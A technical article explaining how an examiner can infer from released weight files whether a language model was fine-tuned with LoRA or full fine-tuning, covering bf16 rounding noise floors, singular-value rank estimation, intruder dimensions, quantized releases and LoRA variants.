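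LoRA can change the embedding and output matrices, depending on the settings, although Verma concludes that it cannot. Common LoRA software lets the maker attach adapters to those matrices or train them in full alongside the adapters. Someone doing full fine-tuning can also freeze the matrices, so an unchanged embedding is evidence for LoRA but doesn't prove it.

When a maker has used LoRA, the list of changed tensors usually shows which matrices it was applied to. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) attached a rank-32 LoRA to three groups of matrices in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights: the attention matrices, the input matrices of the Mamba layers (an alternative to attention), and the "shared experts", MLP blocks that process every token. All other tensors in the resulting model are byte-identical to NVIDIA's.

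Unchanged normalization vectors are weaker evidence than an unchanged embedding. Their entries are often near 1, where bf16 numbers are so far apart that gentle training may not change the stored values.

### How bf16 rounding erases small changes

A bf16 number has a sign, an exponent e and a fraction code c from 0 to 127, and its size is (1 + c/128) · 2ᵉ (*Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair*, 2026). This gives 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, and the spacing doubles at every power of two. Saving a weight in bf16 rounds it to the nearest of these values, so a change of less than half the spacing leaves the stored weight unchanged.

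Suppose training adds 0.00001 to several weights of different sizes:

| Weight near | Spacing | Change in the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.0078 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 0.000015 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000114 |

Rounding erases the same change from the large weights and makes it somewhat too big in the small ones. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), bf16 always loses a change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and loses some changes of up to 1/256.

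This can disguise a LoRA. In the example below, training adds 0.00001 to every weight, which is a change of rank one. The changes are in millionths:

```
base weights               change from training    change in the file
0.02     0.0005   0.03         10  10  10            0    11.4   0
0.0004   0.01     0.02         10  10  10            9.5   0     0
0.02     0.03     0.0003       10  10  10            0     0     9.5
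```

Only three of the nine entries are still nonzero after rounding, one in each row and column, so the difference in the released file has rank three. An examiner who counted its nonzero singular values would not see that the update was low-rank.

In Sandha and colleagues' derivative, the median change before rounding was 1.5% of one bf16 step, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed after rounding. The difference in the released file was 34% as large as the LoRA update and had a cosine of only 0.26 with it, so about 7% of the difference's squared norm lies along the trained update.

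The size of the surviving difference also does not indicate its effect. Sandha and colleagues trained this model with the rounding built into every training step, so that the part of the update that survived would produce the intended effect. They also trained an ordinary LoRA on the same data, and merging it preserved the same share of the update, with the same cosine. Yet the model trained with rounding solved 69.1% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the ordinary version solved 63.5%, about the same as the unmodified model in their own runs. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also warns that a gentle update can vanish in bf16, and that most of an update's entries can vanish without changing the model's behaviour.

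### Counting unchanged weights

If both files are in bf16, the safest test for an unchanged weight is whether the stored bits are the same. Some studies have instead used a fixed tolerance, such as 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, show why this fails: the weights 0.000001 and 0.000002 pass as equal, although they are about 134 bf16 steps apart. They use a relative tolerance instead:

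|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bf16 numbers of normal size always differ by more than 1/256 (about 0.0039) of the larger one, so the test is equivalent to comparing their bits.

Rounding can leave a high share of weights unchanged even if the maker froze none of them. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) repeated the preference training of OLMo-2-1B twice from its published starting point, keeping the weights in 32-bit format throughout. Saving the results in bf16 left 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights identical to the start. The figure for the developer's own release is 47.9%, so rounding on saving is enough to explain it.

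Rounding during training has a larger effect. Many training programs keep a 32-bit "master copy" of the weights, in which small steps can add up. Without one, the program rounds the weights to bf16 after every step, so a weight too large for a single step to change never changes. Shiromani puts the limit at 256 to 512 times the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.000005, rounding froze about 90% of the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

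Training without a master copy is common in at least one field, robot control. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training robot-control models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe that keeps no master copy. In 40 public fine-tunes of one such model, SmolVLA, a median of 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the base model's.

An examiner can look for signs of training without a master copy by plotting the share of unchanged weights against weight size. Such training should produce a cut-off size above which almost no weights have changed, and that cut-off would give a rough idea of the learning rate. The overall share of unchanged weights is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning also tends to leave many weights unchanged.

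Rounding can reveal an edit even without the base model. If a maker multiplies a row of weights by a factor that isn't a power of two and saves the result in bf16, some of the 128 fraction codes no longer occur in that row. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* gives an example of a rescaled row of 12,288 weights that left 18 codes unused, while every row of the original matrix used all 128. Reversing a row's signs leaves no such gap because it doesn't change the fraction codes.

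### The noise floor

To measure the rank of a change, the examiner needs to know how large a singular value can come from rounding alone. A fixed cut-off is a poor guide because it can give a real change and pure noise almost the same rank. When Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest, a fully fine-tuned model's difference had 97% of the maximum rank, and pure noise had 99.6%.

Suppose that each rounding error is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero. Its standard deviation s is then the step divided by √12. Let E be the n by m matrix of these errors. Its largest singular value is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length one. For a vector v chosen without reference to E, each of the n entries of Ev has a variance of s², so the length of Ev is about s√n. Choosing the v that makes Ev as long as possible adds about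 s√m. For large matrices, the noise floor is therefore:

σ₁(E) ≈ s(√n + √m)

Altaf uses the equivalent result from random-matrix theory, and it closely matched the differences between randomly initialized models for every matrix shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose weights are all near 0.02, the step is 0.00012, so s is 0.000035 and the floor is 0.000035 × (64 + 64), or about 0.0045. If a rank-16 LoRA has changed the typical entry by one step and its 16 directions are equally strong, each has a singular value of 0.125, about 28 times the floor. Rounding is conspicuous in individual entries, but the LoRA stands out in the singular values because its change is concentrated in 16 directions while the rounding error is spread over thousands.

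The examiner then counts the singular values of ΔW above the floor. If the true change has rank r, Weyl's inequality guarantees that at most r of them exceed the largest singular value of the rounding errors. The count is therefore a lower bound on the true rank, and it misses any direction too weak to rise above the floor. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) similarly cautions that this kind of cutoff doesn't separate signal from noise exactly.

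Real matrices contain weights of many sizes, so the rounding step varies between weights. Altaf simulates the rounding errors by drawing a random error of up to half a step for each weight, then takes the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. Altaf simulates errors for both models, which is cautious. If the maker started from the published bf16 base, only the derivative has new rounding errors, and simulating both raises the floor by a factor of about 1.4.

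The independence assumption fails when the changes are small compared with the rounding steps. The base weights already sit exactly on bf16 values, so a change of less than half a rounding step produces an error that cancels it completely, and the errors follow the pattern of the update instead of being random. Altaf therefore also reports the share of entries that are exactly zero. Shiromani found that this share was 67–79% in the differences produced by preference training in three released models. Training without a master copy also breaks the assumption, because the errors build up over many training steps.

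When most entries are zero, the examiner can estimate the floor from ΔW by giving each nonzero entry a random sign and recomputing the largest singular value. This keeps the sizes and positions of the surviving changes but destroys any low-rank pattern in their signs. In Sandha and colleagues' merge, about 9% of the update survived along the trained direction. If the 32 directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix were equally strong and shrank equally, each would have a singular value only about 1.5 times this floor. A LoRA that changed the weights much less would probably be undetectable by this method.

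### Quantized releases

Quantized formats have far fewer values than bf16. The common 8-bit format FP8 (E4M3) has steps 16 times as large as bf16's for weights of similar size. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format, each small block of weights shares a scale factor, and each weight in the block is either zero or one of seven magnitudes, positive or negative. An examiner can still recover different things depending on whether the maker quantized the model before or after changing it.

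If the maker merged a LoRA into the bf16 base and then quantized the merged weights, the difference from the bf16 base is the LoRA update plus quantization error. The base weights lie at arbitrary points between the quantization levels, so the errors are nearly independent of the update and the noise-floor formula works fairly well. For the rank-16 example, the floor rises to about 0.07 in FP8, which is still below the LoRA's singular values of 0.125. In a simple 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced levels from −0.05 to 0.05, the floor is about 0.25, which is high enough to hide the LoRA.

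An examiner can also quantize the base with the same software and settings, then compare the stored codes. If they all match, the release is just a quantized copy. This works only if the examiner can repeat the procedure. GPTQ, for instance, uses sample text to choose its codes, and the examiner may not have that text.

If the maker instead merges the LoRA into a model that is already quantized, the weights start on the coarse steps and rounding erases small changes. Sandha and colleagues tested this by merging their bf16 adapter into NVIDIA's quantized release while keeping its scale factors. The FP8 matrices kept 8–12% of the size of the update. No codes changed in the 4-bit shared experts, so an examiner would list those matrices as untouched even though the maker had attached adapters to them.

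*QA-LoRA* (2023) describes a way to merge an adapter without this loss. Its quantized format gives each group of weights a scale and an offset, called a zero-point, and merging changes only the zero-points. An examiner would find the same codes and scales as in the base but different zero-points. After conversion to ordinary numbers, the difference from the base is constant within each group and, apart from any rounding of the zero-points, has no higher rank than the adapter.

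The most misleading case is a bf16 release whose weights were once quantized to 4 bits. To save memory, many makers train a LoRA on a 4-bit copy of the base. Some then convert that copy back to 16 bits, add the LoRA and publish the sum. Subtracting the original base leaves the LoRA update plus the 4-bit error, so every quantized matrix shows a dense, full-rank change, much like full fine-tuning. Converting the base to the same 4-bit format and back before subtracting it leaves only the LoRA update and ordinary bf16 rounding. An examiner who finds an unexpectedly dense difference should try this with the common 4-bit formats before concluding that the maker retrained every weight.

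## Recognizing LoRA

When a maker merges a LoRA into a model's weights, the change to each adapted matrix has a fixed maximum rank. Ordinary full fine-tuning has no such limit. Finding changes of the same low rank across many matrices is therefore good evidence of LoRA, and an examiner can often tell which rank the maker chose.

### Why the rank cannot exceed r

For each adapted matrix, LoRA computes

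W′ = W + γBA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Usually γ = α/r, where α is a setting the maker chooses. To see what the change does to an input x, apply the two thin matrices in turn. A reduces x to r numbers, and B uses those numbers as the amounts of its r columns to add together. Whatever the input, the output of the change is a mixture of the same r columns, so the rank of ΔW is at most r. Longer training changes the columns but can't add another one, and γ only changes the size of the result.

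The examiner recovers only the product γBA, not its factors, because BM and M⁻¹A give the same product as B and A for any invertible r by r matrix M. *W2T* (2026), which infers an adapter's properties from its weights, avoids this ambiguity by converting each update to its singular value decomposition. An examiner who has decomposed ΔW already has the update in this form.

### Reading the rank from the largest drop

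In a bf16 release, rounding adds thousands of small singular values to the r that come from the LoRA. One way to find r is to count the singular values above the noise floor. Another is to divide each singular value by the next and look for the largest ratio. Here are the first seven singular values for an invented rank-4 LoRA:

```
position         1      2      3      4      5       6       7
σ               0.30   0.21   0.14   0.09   0.0045  0.0045  0.0045
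σ / next σ      1.4    1.5    1.6    20     1.0     1.0
```

The largest ratio comes after the fourth value, so the estimate is r = 4. This method doesn't need an estimate of the noise floor. However, every matrix has a largest ratio, including one that the maker fully fine-tuned, so the examiner has to check that the drop is steep. The last few singular values of a square matrix can also be so close to zero that their ratios are large by accident.

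The rank function in standard software is unsuitable for released files because its cutoff is too low. PyTorch's version counts the singular values above max(m, n) · σ₁ · ε, where m and n are the matrix's dimensions and ε is the precision of the number format. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) multiplies this cutoff by ten to exclude rounding errors from the calculation itself, but rounding to bf16 causes much larger errors. For the rank-16 LoRA in the earlier noise-floor example, with singular values of 0.125, even the raised cutoff is 0.0006, below the noise floor of 0.0045, so the function would report a rank in the thousands.

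The largest drop can also come too early. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares two successive training stages of a chess model, each with a rank-16 LoRA. In one MLP down matrix, a single direction held 89.2% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values) of the difference between the stages, so the first singular value was at least 2.8 times the second. If the weakest direction of such an update were less than 2.8 times the noise floor, the largest drop could come after the first value, and the examiner would read the rank as one. Orthogonalization also leaves a rank-one difference, so the examiner could mistake LoRA for orthogonalization.

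Comparing many matrices guards against such errors, because standard LoRA uses one rank throughout the model. If the singular values drop after the 16th in most of the adapted matrices and after the first or third in a few, the maker probably used rank 16. The comparison doesn't help if the adapter's changes were too small to survive rounding in any matrix. When Sandha and colleagues merged a version of their adapter from only five steps into training, it kept 7% of its size in bf16, compared with 34% for the adapter they released.

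### Estimating the rank of a disguised model

Subtraction fails if the maker has disguised the weights. Reordering the rows of a layer's value matrix, and the columns of its output matrix to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the difference from the base high-rank. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates the rank from what each layer computes, without comparing its weights directly.

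It relies on the input being a single token. The token can then attend only to itself, so the query and key matrices have no effect. The attention step just adds W_O·W_V·h to the residual stream, where h is the normalized input and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The reordering described above doesn't change this product.

The method works layer by layer:

1. Run single-token words through the base model and record the input to each layer.
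2. Give the same input to the matching layer of the suspect model and record its output.
3. Reconstruct the suspect's residual stream between the attention and MLP steps. To do this, adjust a guess by gradient descent until the base model's own MLP turns it into the recorded output.
4. Subtract the base model's residual stream at the same point.
5. Stack the differences for half as many tokens as the stream has coordinates, and find the largest ratio between consecutive singular values.
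6. Repeat with other random sets of tokens and keep the lowest rank, since some reconstructions are poor.

Liang and colleagues then use the estimates from the 10% of layers with the sharpest drops. The middle layers gave more reliable results than the first and last ones.

If the maker trained both the value and the output matrices, the estimate is about twice the LoRA's rank. The reason is visible in the change to their product:

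(W_O + B₂A₂)(W_V + B₁A₁) − W_O·W_V = (W_O + B₂A₂)B₁A₁ + B₂A₂W_V

Each of the two terms on the right has rank at most r, so the sum can have rank 2r. If the maker trained only the value matrix, B₂A₂ is zero and the rank is at most r.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 31 public LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion weights. These are some of the results:

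| Base model | True rank | Output matrix trained? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | No | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | No | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128 | No | 133 |
| Llama-3-70B | 512 | No | 517 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Yes | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | Yes | 256 |

After accounting for the doubling, 19 of the 31 estimates were exact and the other 12 were too high by two to five. All the true ranks were powers of two, which model makers usually choose, so rounding each estimate down to a power of two would have corrected every error.

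Rounding can't resolve the doubling, though, because an estimate of 64 fits either a rank-64 LoRA on the value matrix alone or a rank-32 LoRA on both matrices. According to the paper, a layer's inputs and outputs determine both matrices, but the proof shows this only for their product. An examiner with an undisguised model should therefore subtract the matrices one at a time.

The method also works only if the LoRA did not change the MLP matrices, because step 3 uses the base model's MLP in place of the suspect's. This excludes many releases, since makers often adapt the MLP too, as Sandha and colleagues did. The method would not detect a LoRA on only the query and key matrices, because those matrices do not affect the output when the input is a single token.

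The experiment supports using the method to measure the rank of a known LoRA, but it didn't test whether the method can detect LoRA in the first place. All 31 models were LoRA fine-tunes, so the results don't show how often the method would report a convincing rank for a model made in some other way.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also leave a trace in the altered matrix W′ itself. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of fine-tuned matrices with those of the base. After full fine-tuning, each leading vector closely matched one in the base matrix, but after LoRA, some matched none. The researchers call these unmatched vectors intruder dimensions.

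To count the intruders in one matrix:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W and W′.
2. Take the k left vectors of W′ with the largest singular values. The main experiments use k = 10.
3. Find the absolute cosine between each of these vectors and every left vector of W.
4. Count a vector as an intruder if even its highest cosine is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

A vector can resemble none of the base vectors even when those vectors together span the whole space. For example, a vector that mixes 4,096 perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

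A random direction is nearly such a mixture, so adding a large enough multiple of a random rank-one matrix to W creates a new leading singular vector that resembles none of the old ones. LoRA is prone to this because it puts its whole change into a few directions, and multiplying B by A tends to make the strongest of them even stronger. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed A so that all its singular values were 1 and trained only B, the number of leading intruders fell sharply.

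They looked for intruders in two main groups of models. The first was versions of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained on code or mathematics. The LoRA versions had intruders at ranks up to 256, but at rank 2,048 the mathematics version had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. The second group was versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, trained on six classification tasks. Its LoRA versions consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16. The fully fine-tuned models in both groups had almost none, even at loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

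Learning rate may partly explain why intruders became rarer at higher ranks in RoBERTa. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate at rank 64 was 1/64 of the rate at rank 1. In a separate test, lower learning rates produced fewer intruders. When they instead fixed α at 8, intruders appeared at every rank.

The restriction to the leading vectors matters because LoRA and full fine-tuning gave very similar results when the researchers counted intruders throughout the spectrum of LLaMA2-7B models trained on code. They suggest that code is so different from ordinary text that it requires larger changes. Singular values also lie closer together further down the spectrum, so even a small change to the matrix can mix neighbouring vectors there.

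An examiner who has found a clean low-rank difference has little need for this test. It should be more useful when a dense change obscures the LoRA's low rank, such as when the maker rounded the weights to 4 bits or the examiner subtracted a close relative of the true base. Such changes give ΔW full rank, but small ones shouldn't hide a new singular vector with a large singular value in W′.

A maker may also weaken intruders to restore lost abilities rather than to hide the LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders cause a model to lose some of its earlier abilities. In a rank-256 LoRA trained on mathematics, reducing the leading intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the damage and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. This repair subtracts a rank-one piece from each matrix, so it raises the rank of ΔW by at most one. The rank test would still find the LoRA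 even if the intruder test no longer did.

### How strong an update must be to create an intruder

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive a formula for how strong a LoRA has to be before an intruder appears in a given matrix. They multiply the released update by an adjustable strength s, so the matrix becomes W + sγBA and s = 1 is the model as released. The predicted critical strength is

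s* = θ / σ₁(γBA)

The denominator is the largest singular value of the update. The numerator θ depends only on the singular values of the base matrix, which the formula combines in three steps:

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) · [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

θ = 1/√D(z₀)

Here p is the number of singular values, c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. For a square matrix, c = 1 and θ = 1/φ(z₀). When many of the base's singular values lie just below z₀, the sum is large and the threshold is lower, so a new direction needs less strength to stand out. In a large square matrix of random noise, for example, θ is half the largest singular value.

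The derivation assumes that the update's strongest direction is unrelated to the base's singular vectors. Xie and Alanwar tested this assumption with artificial updates. Concentrated updates in random directions created intruders in every matrix they tried, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates along the base's leading singular vectors never created any, because they only strengthened existing directions.

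To test the formula on real LoRAs, they trained 18 adapters on seven base models, varied s over a hundredfold range and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of 9,840 scans, each covering one matrix in one adapter. For six adapters that other people had published, it was that close 81% of the time.

The 82% is less impressive than it seems because thresholds within one adapter are so similar that using the adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices would be right 83% of the time. The prediction also depends on how far z₀ lies above the largest singular value. Varying this distance over the range Xie and Alanwar considered typically changed θ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the base models, more than the test's tolerance.

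Better evidence comes from predicting which matrices have intruders at the released strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. A single threshold for the whole adapter could do no better than chance. Unlike the median, the formula gives a prediction before anyone trains or scans an adapter.

An examiner can apply the formula without knowing B, A or γ, because σ₁(γBA) is the largest singular value of ΔW. The ratio of this value to θ shows how close a matrix is to the threshold. Across 53 adapters, a matrix had a 50% chance of containing an intruder when the ratio was 0.85, or 0.61 for Mistral adapters. If the ratio is far below these values in every matrix, the absence of intruders is not evidence against LoRA.

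### Why many LoRAs leave no intruders

LoRAs trained with the same recipe can leave very different numbers of intruders. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters with identical settings on several base models and counted how many of the adapted matrices had an intruder at the released strength. None did in OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% did in Qwen and Llama, and 91% did in Mistral.

Even for a single base, the learning rate can make the difference between none and all. The table shows the results for rank-256 LoRAs trained on mathematics with Mistral-7B:

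| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

Makers have good reason to choose the lower learning rates. When the rate was halved from 0.0002 to 0.0001, the model lost less of its earlier abilities and scored slightly higher on a mathematics test. A carefully trained LoRA is therefore less likely to leave intruders.

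Xie and Alanwar found that intruders became more common as rank rose, the opposite of what Shuttleworth and colleagues found. The share of Mistral matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate at 0.0002 instead of lowering it as they raised the rank, which may partly explain the difference. Whatever the reason, an examiner can't use the number of intruders to estimate the rank.

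Finding intruders is more informative than not finding them. Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. Full fine-tuning spread the change over hundreds of directions, so the strongest one was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. Intruders appeared in 0.5% of Qwen's matrices and none of Llama's. Intruders in a large share of matrices are therefore strong evidence of a concentrated update, most likely a LoRA, but a single intruder is not.

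### Stacked adapters

Makers often train a model in stages, merging one LoRA before starting the next. The total change is then

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

and its rank can be as high as r₁ + r₂, so two rank-16 LoRAs can look like one of rank 32. In *G³-LoRA* (2026), a study of video generation, combining five rank-8 adapters gave one of rank 40, and combining five of rank 128 gave one of rank 640. A rank such as 40 that isn't a power of two suggests a combination, but it doesn't reveal the parts, since 8 + 32 also makes 40.

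If one adapter is much stronger than the other, the singular values may show two drops, for example after 16 and again after 32. Adapters of similar strength produce only the second drop. If the maker also published the intermediate model from between the two stages, the examiner can subtract it and measure each adapter separately.

This works only if the second stage used a new adapter. If the maker kept training the old one, subtracting the earlier version from the later one can leave a difference of rank 32, even though both versions differ from the original base by rank 16. *The Weight of Silence* points this out for its chess model.

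Intruders accumulate in a similar way. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging a new LoRA after each, and every task added its own intruders. After enough merges, the combined rank is no longer informative. For example, 256 stages of rank 16 can produce a full-rank difference in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, even though the maker used only LoRA.

### Variants of LoRA

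Several variants of LoRA change how it trains, and some also change the rank of the difference. The last column below follows from the construction of each variant:

| Variant | Difference from standard LoRA | Rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA+ | Uses separate learning rates for A and B | At most r |
| rsLoRA | Scales the update by α/√r instead of α/r | At most r |
| VeRA | Keeps B and A fixed and random, and trains only scaling factors | At most r |
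| AdaLoRA | Assigns different ranks to different matrices | Varies between matrices |
| PiSSA | Starts B and A from the leading pieces of W | At most 2r |
| DoRA | Also trains a separate magnitude for the weights | Usually full |

PiSSA can double the rank of the change because it removes the r largest singular components from W, trains them, and adds the result back. The change is BA − B₀A₀, where B₀A₀ is the part it removed. Each term has rank at most r, so the difference can have rank up to 2r, and a rank-16 PiSSA run can look like a rank-32 LoRA. AdaLoRA lets the rank vary between matrices, so the examiner should judge each matrix by how sharply the singular values of its change drop.

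DoRA is the variant that most easily passes for full fine-tuning. It treats each column of a matrix as a direction and a length, changes the directions with a LoRA and trains the lengths separately. The merged matrix is W′ = (W + BA)S, where S is a diagonal matrix that rescales the columns, so the difference is

ΔW = BAS + W(S − I)

The first term has rank at most r. The rank of the second normally equals the number of rescaled columns, which can be all of them.

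An examiner who suspects DoRA can try to undo the rescaling. Each column of W′ should be a multiple of the matching column of W, plus a small mixture of B's columns. Projecting the new column onto the old one gives an estimate of the multiple. Dividing the new column by this estimate and subtracting the old one should leave roughly the matching column of BA. The estimate is slightly off if the LoRA moved the column partly along its own direction, but this error should usually be small in a matrix with thousands of rows. If the singular values of the corrected difference drop steeply and those of W′ − W did not, that would be good evidence of DoRA.

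Intruders may also appear in these variants. Shuttleworth and colleagues found them in RoBERTa models trained with LoRA+, VeRA, AdaLoRA and PiSSA. Xie and Alanwar report intruders in 64% of matrices for a rank-64 DoRA on Mistral, close to the 66% for standard LoRA. But their scan works on updates of the form sγBA, so the DoRA figure may leave out the rescaling. rsLoRA makes intruders more common because its scaling factor at rank 64 is eight times standard LoRA's. The share of matrices with an intruder rose from 66% to 96% in Mistral and from 1% to 66% in Qwen.

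### Very high ranks

LoRA becomes harder to recognize as its rank approaches the width of the matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-2,048 LoRA should still leave half the singular values at the noise floor, but it spreads its change over 128 times as many directions as a rank-16 LoRA. If the total change is the same size and all directions are equally strong, each singular value is about 1/11 as large. The singular value of 0.125 in the earlier example would then be 0.011, only 2.4 times the noise floor of 0.0045. Real directions differ in strength, so many would fall below the floor, and the singular values would decline gradually instead of dropping sharply.

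A LoRA's rank no longer limits the update when it equals the full width of the matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRAs of rank 768 on RoBERTa-base, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, so updates to matrices of that width could have any rank.

High-rank LoRAs don't always use all the ranks available to them. For these rank-768 adapters, the researchers measured the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of the change. It was below 50 when they fixed α at 8 and generally above 100 when α was twice the rank. An examiner would probably guess that the adapters with α fixed at 8 had a much lower rank than their maker set.

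### Low rank without LoRA

Full fine-tuning can also produce a concentrated change if the maker trains on very little data. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so one step of plain gradient descent on 20 tokens changes a matrix by rank 20 at most. When *Behemoth* (2026), which tests methods for editing facts in small models, fully fine-tuned a model on a single edit, fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions accounted for 95% of the change in a matrix. Most makers use optimizers such as Adam that rescale each weight's step separately, which removes the strict limit on rank but can still leave most of the change in a few directions. The examiner should therefore look for a sharp drop to the noise floor and not rely on the share of the change in the leading directions.

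GaLore, another training method, saves memory by restricting each gradient to a low-rank subspace. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) explains that the total update can still reach full rank because the subspace can change during training. A long run should therefore resemble full fine-tuning, but a run short enough to stay in one subspace would leave a low-rank difference like a LoRA's.

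A maker can also produce an exact low-rank difference after training. *PHLoRA* (2025) turns a fully fine-tuned model into an adapter by subtracting the base and keeping only the r largest pieces of the difference in each matrix. This makes the model cheaper to serve because one copy of the base can support many small adapters. If the maker instead merges the adapter back into the base and releases the result, its difference from the base has rank at most r before rounding, with the same steep drop as a trained LoRA of that rank.

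The rank test can't distinguish a trained LoRA from a compressed full fine-tune. Intruder dimensions would favour a trained LoRA, because full fine-tuning rarely creates any and discarding the weaker components of its update doesn't strengthen the rest. If there are none, the release could be a compressed full fine-tune or a gently trained LoRA. In that case, the examiner can report that the maker applied a rank-r update to the base, but not that the maker trained it with LoRA.

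## Recognizing full fine-tuning and the kind of training behind it

A merged LoRA has a maximum rank that an examiner can look for. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so an examiner has to infer it from several weaker signs: nearly every tensor changes, the energy of the weight difference spreads over many directions, and the leading singular vectors still closely match the base model's.

The first sign is which tensors changed. LoRA leaves whole tensors untouched, while full fine-tuning usually changes at least some weights in almost all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with the versions they were trained from. Even where most weights had stayed the same, the changed ones were spread fairly evenly over all layers and matrix types. Only the normalization vectors hardly changed.

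### Counting directions with the participation ratio

The participation ratio is a count of how many directions effectively share the energy of a weight difference. The usual formula is

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

where the σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. If they are 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 12²/84, or about 1.7, because the first direction holds three quarters of the energy. The rank is 4 in that case, however weak the last three directions are.

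A matrix of rank r has a participation ratio of at most r, so a rank-16 LoRA cannot exceed 16 before rounding. Xie and Alanwar measured roughly 385 for their full fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for that of Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding noise alone gives an even higher ratio, about nm/(n + m) for independent errors in an n by m matrix, which is 2,048 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

Rounding can therefore make a LoRA's participation ratio look like that of full fine-tuning. The earlier rank-16 example has 16 singular values of 0.125 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its ratio is about 19 in a bf16 release but about 1,750 if the maker quantized the merged weights to FP8, even though all 16 values are still above the noise floor. An examiner should look for a sharp drop in the singular values first and use the participation ratio only if there is none. A ratio of 385 also doesn't rule out a LoRA of rank 512.

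A low count doesn't prove that LoRA was used, either. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) measured the stable rank in 12 chains of released models, each made up of a pretrained base and the versions trained from it. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, and it can never exceed the participation ratio. For supervised fine-tuning it averaged between 11 and 382, depending on the model, and for one model trained by reinforcement learning it was only 6.6. A stable rank of 6.6 means that the strongest direction holds about a seventh of the matrix's energy. However, these models lack a sharp drop to the noise floor at the same rank in matrix after matrix.

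### Why the leading singular vectors survive

Xie and Alanwar found almost no intruder dimensions in their two full fine-tunes, which they attribute to the update being spread out. The strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% (Qwen) or 0.8% (Llama) of the threshold for creating an intruder dimension.

Spreading the update across many directions can explain only part of this gap. By the definition of the participation ratio (PR), an update's norm is at most √PR times its largest singular value, or about 20 times for Qwen. If the strongest direction is at 0.005 of the threshold, packing the entire update into one new direction would bring it to only about a tenth of the threshold. These updates must also have been small overall, or have lain mostly along the base model's own leading directions, which the measurement leaves out. A more aggressive full fine-tune could come much closer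 to the threshold, so an examiner shouldn't assume that full fine-tuning always leaves such a wide gap.

The base model's singular values barely move either. Qi and colleagues measured the largest shift in any of a matrix's singular values as a share of the matrix's largest singular value. This shift averaged less than 0.04% when reinforcement learning or preference training followed supervised training, and 8.6% in the heaviest supervised case. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the leading singular vectors only slightly, while supervised training rotated them noticeably more.

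### How many weights each kind of training leaves unchanged

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

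They found that reinforcement learning, in this broad sense, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in ten released models, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. This difference would make a convenient test, since an examiner only has to count the unchanged weights.

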